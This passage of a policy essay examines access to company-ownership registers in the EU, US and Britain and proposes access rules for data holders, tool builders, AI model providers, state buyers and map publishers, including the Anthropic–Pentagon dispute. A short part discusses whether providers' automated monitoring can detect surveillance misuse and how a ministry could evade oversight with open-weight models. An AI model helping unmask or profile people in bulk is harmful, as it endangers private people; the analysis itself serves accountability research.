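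Access Info (2022), a group that campaigns for the right to information, picked out three other points in the ruling. The court said that the press and civil-society organisations working against money laundering have a legitimate interest in the registers, and that fighting money laundering is primarily a job for public authorities and banks. It also held that the EU's principle of transparency exists to keep public bodies accountable and can't by itself justify exposing private owners. Access Info would answer that owning a company is partly a public matter. This argument has some merit, since the state gives company owners a valuable protection, limited liability for the company's debts.

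### Which registers closed

The Netherlands shut its register the next day. Austria, Belgium and Malta followed, and Germany announced the closure of its register on 30 November, according to the investigative outlet VSquare. The Tax Justice Network also lists Cyprus, Finland, Greece, Ireland and Luxembourg. Sweden at first kept its register open because officials thought closing it would do far too much damage, but later restricted it.

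Transparency International's *EU court ruling on beneficial ownership registers* (2023) counted 14 countries whose registers were still public a year after the ruling. Some of these registers restricted access. In Hungary, users had to identify themselves, pay a fee and download entries one at a time.

Public use of Germany's register fell by nearly three-quarters after its closure. Members of the public looked up entries 295,332 times in 2022, when the register was open for most of the year, and just over 60,000 times from January to September 2023, or about 80,000 a year. The register had 33 employees to review these requests, along with new registrations and owners' applications for secrecy. If each request needed its own review, they had to handle more than 300 every working day.

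Czechia followed by closing its public register on 17 December 2025, according to the ownership-data vendor Kyckr. In October, Соколова and Николов (2026) reported in *България затваря достъпа до действителните собственици на фирмите заради ЕС* ("Bulgaria closes access to companies' real owners because of the EU") that Bulgaria plans to end free access by 17 December 2027.

The court has also extended its reasoning to ordinary shareholders. Latvia published their names, personal identification numbers, contact addresses and email addresses, and let unidentified users download all of it in bulk. Seventeen minority shareholders complained. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-798/24* (2026), delivered on 3 September, holds that EU law forbids publishing such data online without conditions on access. This was an easier case than WM's, because a thief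 can do far more with an identification number and a contact address than with a birth month.

### The replacement

The EU adopted its sixth anti-money-laundering directive in 2024. Under Article 12, *Specific access rules to beneficial ownership registers for persons with legitimate interest*, some groups don't have to make a full case that they have a legitimate interest. They include journalists, campaign groups and academics whose work is connected with money laundering or the crimes behind it, and people who may do business with the company they are looking up. Anyone else can apply and try to show a legitimate interest.

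Article 13, the European Union's *Procedure for the verification and mutual recognition of a legitimate interest* (2024), requires registers to consider the applicant's occupation and, for most applicants, their connection with the particular company. Journalists and campaign groups don't need a connection. The register has 12 working days to answer, and its approval lasts three years. Other member states must recognise the approval, so a reporter approved in Austria should not have to prove her interest again in Poland. A register can still refuse if it has good reason to think the applicant will misuse the data, or if the owner faces a disproportionate risk of harm such as kidnapping.

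Owners can ask who has looked them up. If the searcher was a journalist or a campaign group, the register may reveal only the occupation. *Estonia Misses EU Deadline on Company Ownership* (Teige, 2026) describes how an owner there could learn that a journalist had checked, but not which one. This gives reporters some protection, but a crooked owner who learns that a journalist has looked can start moving money. In a small country where few reporters cover corruption, he may also be able to guess the name.

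Member states had until 10 July 2026 to put these rules into national law. Only nine of the 27 had told the Commission by then that they had fully done so. One was Malta, whose new regulations took effect on the deadline day, according to Mifsud Advocates, a Maltese law firm. On 25 September the Commission sent formal warnings to the other 18. Abbott Pugh (2026), in *Two months on*, checked what each had done by 25 November, when their time to reply ran out:

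| Progress since the warning | Countries |
|---|---|
| New rules in force | Austria |
| Law passed, but access not yet running | Greece |
| Bill in parliament | Germany, Poland, Netherlands |
| Consultation closed, or plan changed | Bulgaria, Estonia |
| No new step found | The other eleven |

Some countries on the Commission's list, such as France and Luxembourg, already give access to people with a legitimate interest, but their laws don't yet match every article or they haven't notified the Commission. Conversely, a country that has notified the Commission of a complete law may still run a register that is hard to use.

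### What happened to people who applied

Transparency International's *Countdown to new EU beneficial ownership rules* describes the group's attempts to access registers in 14 countries that already had a legitimate-interest system. The group published the results in autumn 2025, so they reflect the systems the directive is meant to improve.

| Country | Result |
|---|---|
| Sweden | Immediate access with an electronic ID |
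| Belgium | An answer in under a week |
| France and Austria | Access after about 20 days |
| Spain | The login didn't work; the group's Spanish branch waited about six months for access |
| Hungary | Refusal after four months, with a demand for proof of close ties to the company |
| Germany | No reply to a request made in March |
| Ireland | Refusal, because the group hadn't linked the company to a convicted person or to assets in a high-risk country |

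Ireland's rule defeats its own purpose. A reporter usually needs the owner's name to find out whether the owner has a conviction, but the register releases the name only after she has shown the conviction. The organisation whose requests were refused is well known and has staff to chase officials, so a freelancer would probably have done worse.

Only France and Spain gave approved users general access to the register. Most of the others required a separate request for each company. No register showed when a person had become an owner, so users couldn't tell a long-held stake from one acquired last month. The new directive gives journalists and campaign groups a right to past ownership data as well.

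### The United States and Britain

The US government has stopped collecting most of this information. A 2021 law required companies to report their owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes unit. The requirement took effect in January 2024 and covered tens of millions of companies. The public never had access to the database, which was for authorities and, under conditions, banks. In March 2025 an interim rule exempted companies formed in the United States, and on 11 August 2026 FinCEN made the exemption permanent. FinCEN will also delete what Americans had already reported.

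Only some foreign companies that register to do business in a US state still have to report their owners, and they report only the non-American ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). A foreigner who wants to stay hidden can therefore set up a company in Delaware instead of registering a foreign one.

Reuters' *Trump administration finalizes ownership reporting exemption for US firms* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the change spared millions of law-abiding business owners a burden without harming national security. Senator Elizabeth Warren called it "a gift to cartels, criminals, and U.S. adversaries" and noted that the form asked only for basic details. They disagree about whether owners should have to file at all, whereas both sides of the EU court case accepted that the police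 should have the data.

Britain, which has left the EU and isn't bound by the ruling, still publishes its register. Anyone can search it for free, without logging in or giving a reason, and can download the whole file. It shows an owner's month and year of birth and a contact address, which can be an office. People at serious risk can apply to have their details hidden.

For years, Companies House, which runs the British register, accepted almost anything companies told it. In November 2025 it began requiring new directors and owners to verify their identity, and it gave existing ones about a year to comply. That should make invented owners rarer, though a verified person can still front for somebody else, as the woman listed behind the Iran-linked cryptocurrency exchanges may have done.

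Britain's openness doesn't extend to all its territories. The British Virgin Islands, where Gunnlaugsson's company Wintris was registered, has chosen to limit access to people with a legitimate interest, as the local law firm O'Neal Webster explains in *Beneficial Ownership Information In The British Virgin Islands, Including Legitimate Interest Access* (2026).

### What openness catches

Anyone who downloads the British file can look for mistakes in it. In 2018 the campaign group Global Witness found about 4,000 owners listed as under two years old. It also found that five people together controlled more than 6,000 companies. A clerk checking one company at a time would have struggled to notice the second pattern, because each entry could look normal.

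Publicity may also deter people from hiding behind companies, but the evidence for this is harder to interpret. In 2020, the year after Luxembourg opened its register of company owners, company deregistrations there exceeded new registrations for the first time. Transparency International EU treats this as a sign of how secretive the country's financial sector had been. Some owners probably left to avoid publicity, but a new filing duty also gives people a reason to close companies they no longer use.

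The group also cites a World Bank finding that 70 per cent of large corruption cases involved anonymously owned companies. That is a good reason to collect owners' names, but it doesn't show that more criminals are caught when the public can see the names than when only the police can.

### Has an open register hurt anyone?

Transparency International EU calls the fear of kidnapping overstated and says there is no evidence that publishing ownership data causes privacy problems. It argues that the registers don't show anyone's net worth and that owners can usually give an office address. The point about net worth is only partly reassuring, because many companies also publish accounts. Someone who sees that a person owns 60 per cent of a company with €50 million of net assets can work out that the owner's share is about €30 million.

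Share registers, which list a company's shareholders, have been used in at least one campaign of intimidation. In 2006 small shareholders in the drug company GlaxoSmithKline received anonymous letters telling them to sell within two weeks or see their names published online. The senders objected to the company's links with an animal-testing laboratory. The British companies law passed that year required anyone requesting a company's list of shareholders to state their purpose, and let the company ask a court to block an improper request. These rules resemble the later legitimate-interest test.

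The evidence on fraud and kidnapping is weaker. In the mid-2010s the British fraud-prevention body Cifas reported that company directors were about 9 per cent of the population and 19 per cent of identity-fraud victims. Public registers may not explain the difference, because directors are also richer than average and thieves can find their names elsewhere. In France, kidnappers seized several cryptocurrency entrepreneurs or their relatives in 2025, and in August that year the government let company directors hide their home addresses in the trade register. It isn't clear that any of the kidnappers used the register. French authorities have also accused a tax official of looking people up for criminals in an internal database, so closing a register to the public doesn't necessarily stop criminals from getting its data.

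These cases support hiding home addresses and protecting small shareholders. They are much weaker evidence against publishing a list that shows only a name, a birth month and a stake. But evidence that such a list had helped a kidnapper would be hard to find, because a register that anyone can search without logging in may have no record of who searched it.

Asking for a reason creates that record, though it doesn't keep out everyone with bad intentions. Mishcon de Reya's *Access to BO-Registers under new EU rules* (2024), a letter from a London law firm to EU leaders, objected to giving journalists access at all. It cited Pablo González, a Spanish journalist whom Poland arrested on suspicion of spying for Russia and later released in a prisoner exchange. A foreign spy could get a press card, but checking applicants and logging their searches is a better response to one suspected spy than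 excluding every reporter. Intelligence services also have other ways to find out who owns a company.

### Programs that need the whole register

Case-by-case approval suits a reporter who already suspects a particular company, but it works badly for a program that looks for suspicious patterns, because the program has to read all the entries before anyone knows which ones are interesting.

For the OpenLux investigation, published in 2021, the French newspaper Le Monde wrote a program that copied Luxembourg's register. The official website let users search for a company but not a person. With the copy, Le Monde and its partners, including OCCRP, could search for a person's name and find every company listed under it. Estonia's register still lets anyone search by name, and Teige notes that this can reveal that two apparently unrelated businesses have the same owner.

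Suppose a newsroom wants to know whether any of a ministry's 500 officials secretly owns one of the 3,000 companies that won its contracts. With a copy of the register, a program can compare the companies' owners with the officials in seconds. If the newsroom knows the officials' birth months, the program can also rule out most people who merely share a name. With case-by-case approval, the newsroom has to make 3,000 requests, which would cost €15,000 at the €5 that Luxembourg and Malta charge for each one. The reporter must also justify each request, though she has no particular reason to suspect any of the companies.

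Restrictions can also stop software. Estonia's e-Business Register announced limits on access in *Change in access to beneficial ownership data from 10 July 2026*, though the government has since delayed them. They apply both to single searches and to the connection other programs use to request data. A mapping tool that relies on that connection would lose the owners' names on the day the limits start, unless its operator had approval.

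The new directive should help approved journalists, who will be able to search registers without justifying each company. Open Ownership's *European Union takes important steps towards standardised and interoperable beneficial ownership information* says it seems that journalists, campaigners and academics will also have access to the full dataset, but that this is still not entirely clear. If a register allows searches but blocks automated ones, the newsroom will have to run its 3,000 checks by hand. If a register does let reporters copy the data, it's unclear whether they could put it on a shared platform such as Aleph. OCCRP vets Aleph's users by its own rules, and many of them would not have a register's approval.

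The directive presumes that companies building anti-money-laundering products have a legitimate interest in looking up company owners, provided they sell those products only to public authorities that fight money laundering and to banks and other businesses legally required to check their customers. A company could therefore build an AI map of Europe's company owners for banks and police, but it couldn't rely on this presumption to sell the map to a newspaper.

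## Which access rules do the cases support?

No government, company or newsroom has adopted the eight access norms proposed below as a set, though most have a precedent. Together they should let a reporter draw the contract map from the invented example but make the protest map hard to draw. Since the software can't distinguish between those maps, the rules have to apply to the people around it.

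| Who must follow it | Rule | Case behind it | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holders of data | Publish bulk data on organisations and little about private people | Global Witness's search of the British register | Honest owners, who lose some privacy |
| Holders of data | Vet people who want to see leaks, give reasons for refusals and allow an appeal | The Epstein files, which exposed victims | Archives that do the vetting, and newcomers who wait |
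| Builders of tools | Keep the source, dates and type with every link | Halimi's contract | Builders and the people who enter the data |
| Builders of tools | Log every search, and open state agencies' logs to an outside auditor | ICE's ELITE app | Agencies |
| AI model providers | Refuse every customer who wants to unmask or profile private people in bulk | The tests on anonymous writers | Providers that lose sales, and honest users who get refusals |
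| State buyers | Get a warrant or equivalent before buying or combining personal data | Webloc | Police, who work more slowly |
| State buyers and publishers | Don't map people by lawful belief or contact with a reporter | Henan's system for journalists | Investigators who lose a shortcut |
| Publishers of maps | Answer anyone who contests a link | Sergio Ramirez's false alert | Publishers |

### Holders of data

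A company register or procurement portal should let anyone download everything it holds about organisations, including accounts, contracts, grants and which company owns which. It should publish much less about people. A name, role, birth month and stake size are enough to identify someone who controls a company. Home addresses, identification numbers and the names of small shareholders should stay private.

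This rule conflicts with the 2022 EU court ruling against making even those few details public, so the EU would need a weaker version. Ownership links between companies would stay public, and people with a legitimate interest would get the owners' names in a complete file that a program can search. The judges objected to unlimited access to personal data, so a public list of which company owns which should survive a challenge, although a company name such as Jan Novak Holdings can still reveal the owner.

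Leaks need stricter handling because they mix wrongdoers with victims and bystanders. Anyone who wants to see a leak should have to explain how they will check the material, store it and protect the innocent people in it. Aleph already vets its users. The proposal adds a deadline, written reasons for a refusal and an appeal to somebody outside the organisation.

EU law has a partial precedent in Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. It gives researchers a way to obtain internal data from platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The process has four steps:

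1. A researcher applies to a national regulator.
2. The regulator checks that the applicant belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, discloses the funding, can keep the data secure and will publish the results. Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from the Irish media regulator, adds that the applicant must need the data to study "systemic risks", such as threats to elections.
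3. If the applicant passes, the regulator sends the platform a reasoned request on the researcher's behalf.
4. The platform can suggest how to provide the data, but the European Commission made clear in its detailed rules that the regulator decides.

An independent body between the applicant and the data holder is useful because it prevents a platform from rejecting a researcher out of fear of the findings. It is too early to say how well this works. Regulators started assessing the first applications on 29 October 2025, according to Medienrat (2025), the media regulator of Belgium's German-speaking community. *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (European Commission, 2026) describes a meeting with platforms almost seven months later that was still meant to help launch the first requests.

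The design also denies internal data to reporters who don't belong to a research organisation. Article 40 has a lighter route for data that is already public, and non-profit groups can use it. The European Commission (2025) lists the conditions for this route as independence from commercial interests, disclosed funding, secure handling and taking only the data the research needs.

Any vetting system gives power to whoever runs it. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* raises this concern about national regulators, since access depends entirely on how they read "systemic risk". A regulator could reject an awkward project by calling it unrelated to systemic risk. The danger is greater for journalists, because a ministry that approved reporters would also learn what each was working on.

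Governments should therefore have no part in deciding who sees a leak. Vetters should judge an applicant's methods, not opinions, and should delete the application once they have decided. Having several archives also helps, because a reporter whom OCCRP refuses can try DARC. These measures reduce the vetter's power but do not remove it, and only one archive may hold the file a freelancer needs.

### Builders of tools

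A mapping tool should export a link only with its source document, dates, type and the evidence that two records concern the same person. Unlike a warning on a website, these details stay with the data when someone loads it into another program. The Swiss company map already stores a dated notice for each connection, so even a small team can do much of this.

A secret police force would also benefit from better sourcing, since it would arrest fewer people by mistake and more of the people it was after. Provenance protects people from false and misread links, but it doesn't protect a dissident whose link to a banned group is real, who has to rely on the limits on state buyers. Provenance can also expose a confidential source, so a newsroom's map should be able to store a reference that only the editor can open.

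Logging has a similar problem. Palantir's software already records what each officer searches for, but the agency reads its own logs. Under the proposed rule, an outside auditor, such as a court or a data protection authority, would read a random sample. If an agency runs 100,000 searches a year, one in a hundred is improper, and the auditor reads 300, the chance of finding at least one improper search is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. If only one in a thousand is improper, the chance falls to 26 per cent, so the auditor would also need to follow up complaints.

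The auditor also needs the power to report on the agency's policy, since the policy itself may be the problem, as with ICE's searches of Medicaid addresses. In its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI similarly asks that government oversight officials be able to oversee high-risk uses of its models, with audit logs where the risk warrants them.

Newsrooms can fairly object that a log of a reporter's searches reveals what she is investigating, and perhaps who her sources are. They should keep their own logs, delete them after a fixed time and not share them outside the newsroom. This is more lenient than the rule for police, which is justified because a reporter who misuses a database can't arrest anyone. It also means that readers have to trust the newsroom to catch staff who misuse the database.

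### AI model providers

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* restricts a lot of network mapping. The version described here took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company terms. Customers may not track a person's movements, communications or associations without consent, even by analysing data collected earlier. They also may not unmask anonymous people or compile dossiers to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm someone. The policy allows journalism that doesn't serve one of the banned purposes.

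OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective from 20 November, forbid customers to aggregate, monitor or profile people's private or sensitive information without permission. Any police, intelligence or national security use needs OpenAI's approval first. Unlike Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's policies have no exception that mentions journalism. A reporter using company registers should have no trouble, because those records aren't private, but one using leaked bank files might.

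Both sets of rules depend heavily on purpose, which a model often can't determine. "List the officers of these forty charities and the other boards they sit on" is a normal request from a reporter, but it would be worrying from a security service. Companies can sometimes infer the purpose from an account's overall activity. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes how the company banned accounts that it linked to Chinese government entities and that had used ChatGPT to help plan surveillance and profile critics.

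The companies also allow exceptions. Anthropic can tailor its limits for a government customer if it judges the safeguards adequate, and OpenAI can approve otherwise prohibited uses case by case. Under the proposed rule, nobody could use the model to unmask or profile private people in bulk. For other exceptions, the provider would publish at least the type of customer and the purpose. The rule would block some honest users, such as a researcher tracing fake accounts who gets a refusal meant for a stalker. A provider could also lose large contracts, as Anthropic found in 2026.

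### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, allowed offensive hacking and analysis of foreign intelligence but banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two bans.

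Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers didn't have in mind when they wrote existing laws. He also worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. ACLU and CDT (2026) supported the company in court with a brief about the dangers of applying AI to data the Defense Department and other agencies already gather. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but told the company that other vendors would never hold a veto over his department.

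On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth labelled the company a supply chain risk and banned defence contractors from doing business with it.

The next day OpenAI announced its own agreement, which let the department use its models for "all lawful purposes". The published terms restricted only the monitoring of "private information", and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) pointed out that this left out data bought from brokers. On 2 March the two sides added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with commercially acquired data (OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives both versions). Without this addition, the department could have avoided the limit by buying data of the kind described earlier, such as Webloc's location trails.

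Critics still found weaknesses in the wording. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* notes that the ban covers only "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, so it may not protect Americans whose records turn up in a large dataset an agency is analysing for another reason. Fortune's *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) reports the objection that the government can change what counts as lawful. OpenAI answers that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today. The published terms only partly support this, because the clause on autonomous weapons cites a dated directive but the one on intelligence refers to "applicable" directives without a date.

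The two companies also differed in how they could enforce their limits. Anthropic's limits were purely contractual. It couldn't see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use. OpenAI runs its models in the cloud, with automatic checks and staff who have security clearance, and says this lets it verify that nobody crosses its red lines. Such checks should catch a blatant request. It is unclear whether they could distinguish a map of a foreign spy ring from a map of American activists when the prompt contains only names and phone numbers.

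Anthropic (2026) explained in a court filing that Hegseth had applied the label under two laws, so it had to sue in two courts. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it, but added that the department could choose any AI supplier it liked. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the label applied under the other law by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority thought the department had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's support for regulation. The judges also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

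On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree because it had reversed three major rulings in the executive's favour since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Until the court decides, the label that the original decision upheld keeps Claude out of military systems and contractors' work for the military.

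The majority held that weighing such risks is a job for the president and the defense secretary. That is a strong objection to letting AI companies set limits on surveillance, since voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. OpenAI concedes in its principles that it "is not elected". But refusing to supply a tool for one purpose is a much smaller power than commanding an army, and the department remained free to buy elsewhere. That freedom also makes company limits weak protection, since one supplier's refusal means little if another agrees. Congress could write the ban on mass surveillance into law, which would bind the department whichever model it bought.

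### State buyers

Under the proposed warrant rule, a state agency would need approval from a judge or another body outside the agency before buying personal data that it would otherwise need a warrant to demand. It would also need approval to combine large sets of records it already holds, with stricter conditions the more the combination could reveal, as Germany's constitutional court required. The rule has to cover searches as well as purchases because agencies have been buying data for years, and a rule limited to new purchases would let them search, without approval, the data they have already bought.

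Police will object that waiting for a judge takes too long in cases such as kidnappings. An agency could therefore search first in a real emergency and seek approval within, say, two days, deleting the results if the judge refuses. In ordinary cases, the delay would let some suspects get away, and nobody knows how many. Published figures on data purchases would help lawmakers weigh the rules. US intelligence agencies now publish some, and Sherman notes that they also have a public framework for acquiring commercial data. There seems to be no reason the FBI and ICE couldn't do the same.

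The belief rule would stop an agency from choosing people for a map because of a lawful opinion, a lawful membership or a conversation with a reporter. It would plainly have ruled out Henan's system. The American memorandum on political violence, NSPM-7, is a harder case, since it cites real killings as well as beliefs. Investigators would say that people who plan attacks usually share an ideology, and that ignoring it means waiting for the attack. Under the rule, a threat, an attempt to buy explosives or a post claiming responsibility for an arson would still justify opening a file. Investigators could then follow that suspect's links, but they couldn't start with everyone who holds the ideology.

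Article 4 of the European Media Freedom Act offers a precedent for restricting access to reporters' contacts. Since August 2025 it has barred EU governments from forcing journalists to reveal their sources, and from detaining, searching or spying on journalists to identify those sources. It also protects people who might know a source's identity because they regularly work with the journalist. A government can depart from these rules only under a specific law, for an overriding public interest in the particular case, and normally with prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. To install spyware, it must also be investigating a serious crime.

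Article 4 may not cover every kind of network map. If a ministry already holds the phone records of everyone at a demonstration, it doesn't need to tap a reporter's phone to find out which of them called a certain newspaper. A government might argue that this isn't surveillance of the reporter. The proposed rule would therefore explicitly cover searches of stored and purchased records.

In the United States, the belief rule has to be voluntary for private publishers because the First Amendment would probably defeat a legal ban. The rule would be uncomfortable for both sides, since the DSA Explorer, Pounds's map of the Democratic Socialists of America, would break it, and so would an anti-fascist list naming people just for attending a lawful rally. LittleSis could keep its board members and large donors but should leave out a nurse who gave $250.

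### Publishers of maps

Anyone on a published map should be able to ask where a link came from, get an answer from a named person within a set time, and have the link corrected if it is wrong. If the two sides still disagree, the map should mark the link as disputed. People must also be able to find out what the map contains, which Ramirez struggled to do.

Handling complaints could take a lot of work. If one in a hundred people on a map the size of Icepick objected, the publisher would have about 410 complaints. At half an hour each, they would take a full-time employee five weeks, though some complaints would take far longer. Rich people could use the procedure to wear down a small newsroom with lawyers' letters. To limit that, a complaint should have to identify a specific error in the source, the date, the type of relationship or the identity of the person. If a minister complained that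 a true link was unfair, the publisher would publish the minister's reply but keep the link.

Corrections also have to reach the copies. Each link could carry a permanent code, and the publisher could list the codes of corrected links so that any program holding a copy can check them. A careful newsroom would use the list, but a stalker probably wouldn't. With police maps, telling a suspect about a link could ruin an investigation, so the auditor could check the link on the person's behalf until the police can safely disclose it.

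### One request, two askers

A hypothetical association called Harbour Watch campaigns against the expansion of a port in an EU country. It has 1,800 names on its mailing list and an anonymous blogger. A reporter suspects that a rival port operator secretly pays for the campaign. The interior ministry has opened a file because someone burned an excavator at the site after one of the association's marches. The reporter and the ministry make the same request to an analyst: "Show me who is behind Harbour Watch, including its funders, officers, members and contacts."

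| What the analyst would need | For the reporter | For the ministry |
|---|---|---|
| The association's officers and large grants | Public | Public |
| The owner of the company that gave the largest grant | Yes, as an approved journalist | Yes, as an authority |
| A leaked file of that company's payments | Yes, if an archive accepts her safeguards | Refused by the archive, but a court can order the company to produce its books |
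| The 1,800 names on the mailing list | No | No |
| Phones near the excavator that night | No | Yes, with a warrant for that place and time |
| The anonymous blogger's name | No, unless there is evidence that the blogger works for the rival | Only if a post claims the fire or gives other evidence of a crime, and a judge agrees |
| Harbour Watch members who talked to the reporter | She already knows and keeps it to herself | No, unless the strict exceptions in Article 4 apply |

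The reporter finds that €400,000 of the €500,000 Harbour Watch received last year came from a small company. The ownership register lists the rival operator's finance director as the company's owner. The leaked file shows the same sum leaving the operator's account two days before the grant. Her map connects the operator, the finance director, the small company and the association. She asks all of them for comment before publication. The association's chair answers that the volunteers knew nothing about the operator, and the reporter prints the answer. The finance director complains that the map shows him owning the company from January, although he bought it in March. She checks, corrects the date and keeps the link.

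The ministry gets its warrant and learns that 140 phones were near the port in the hour around the fire. Detectives find that one belongs to a man who bought a can of petrol that afternoon, and a judge lets them see his calls. They may well arrest him. But when the ministry asks to combine the phone data with the mailing list, the judge refuses, because signing up to a campaign isn't evidence of arson. An auditor later sees both requests in the log.

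So the reporter gets only part of what she asked for, despite her good purpose, and so does the ministry, whose request was far too broad. In both cases the rules allow a search that follows a particular act, a hidden payment or a fire, but not one that covers everyone who agrees with the campaign. The analyst doesn't have to decide whether the person asking is honest. A dishonest reporter could still get the director's name, but that would do much less damage than getting a list of 1,800 supporters.

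### How the ministry could get round the rules

A ministry that dislikes the judge's answer could, for example, download an open-weight model, which anyone can run on their own computers, and use it to read public posts by people who support Harbour Watch. No AI company would see the work, so no company's policy would apply. Many of the 1,800 people have probably liked the association's page or appeared in its photographs, so the ministry could rebuild much of the list without seeing the original.

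An agency could also get around the warrant rule by having someone else make the map, or by looking at a private one like Pounds's map of NoBlogs. The rule therefore has to forbid an agency from consulting a private map that it could not lawfully have made itself. This would be hard to enforce, since an official who reads a public website at home leaves no trace in the agency's log.

The ministry could also collect the data directly from people's phones. *The Upstream Blind Spot* argues that assessments of dual-use AI pay too much attention to the programs that analyse data and too little to the covert collection that feeds them. It uses the example of Pegasus, commercial spyware that can infect a phone without the owner clicking on anything, and adds that private surveillance companies make it harder to hold anyone responsible. Rules that limit only analysis would do little about a ministry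 that had already copied the data from people's phones.

The simplest way around these rules is for the government to exempt itself. It could declare Harbour Watch a threat to national security, which EU treaties leave mainly to member states. Article 4 of the Media Freedom Act respects that division of powers, and a government could cite it to avoid oversight by the judge and the auditor. It could also ask parliament to lower the legal threshold. Courts can strike down such a law, as Germany's did, but that takes years, and the ministry can use the map in the meantime.

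Rules on the use of data fail when a government decides to ignore them, which is a reason to limit what anyone collects. If the port authority never recorded who came to its public hearings, and brokers couldn't sell the location trails of the people who marched, the ministry would have to send officers to find out who took part. It could still do that for a few suspects, but probably not for all 1,800.
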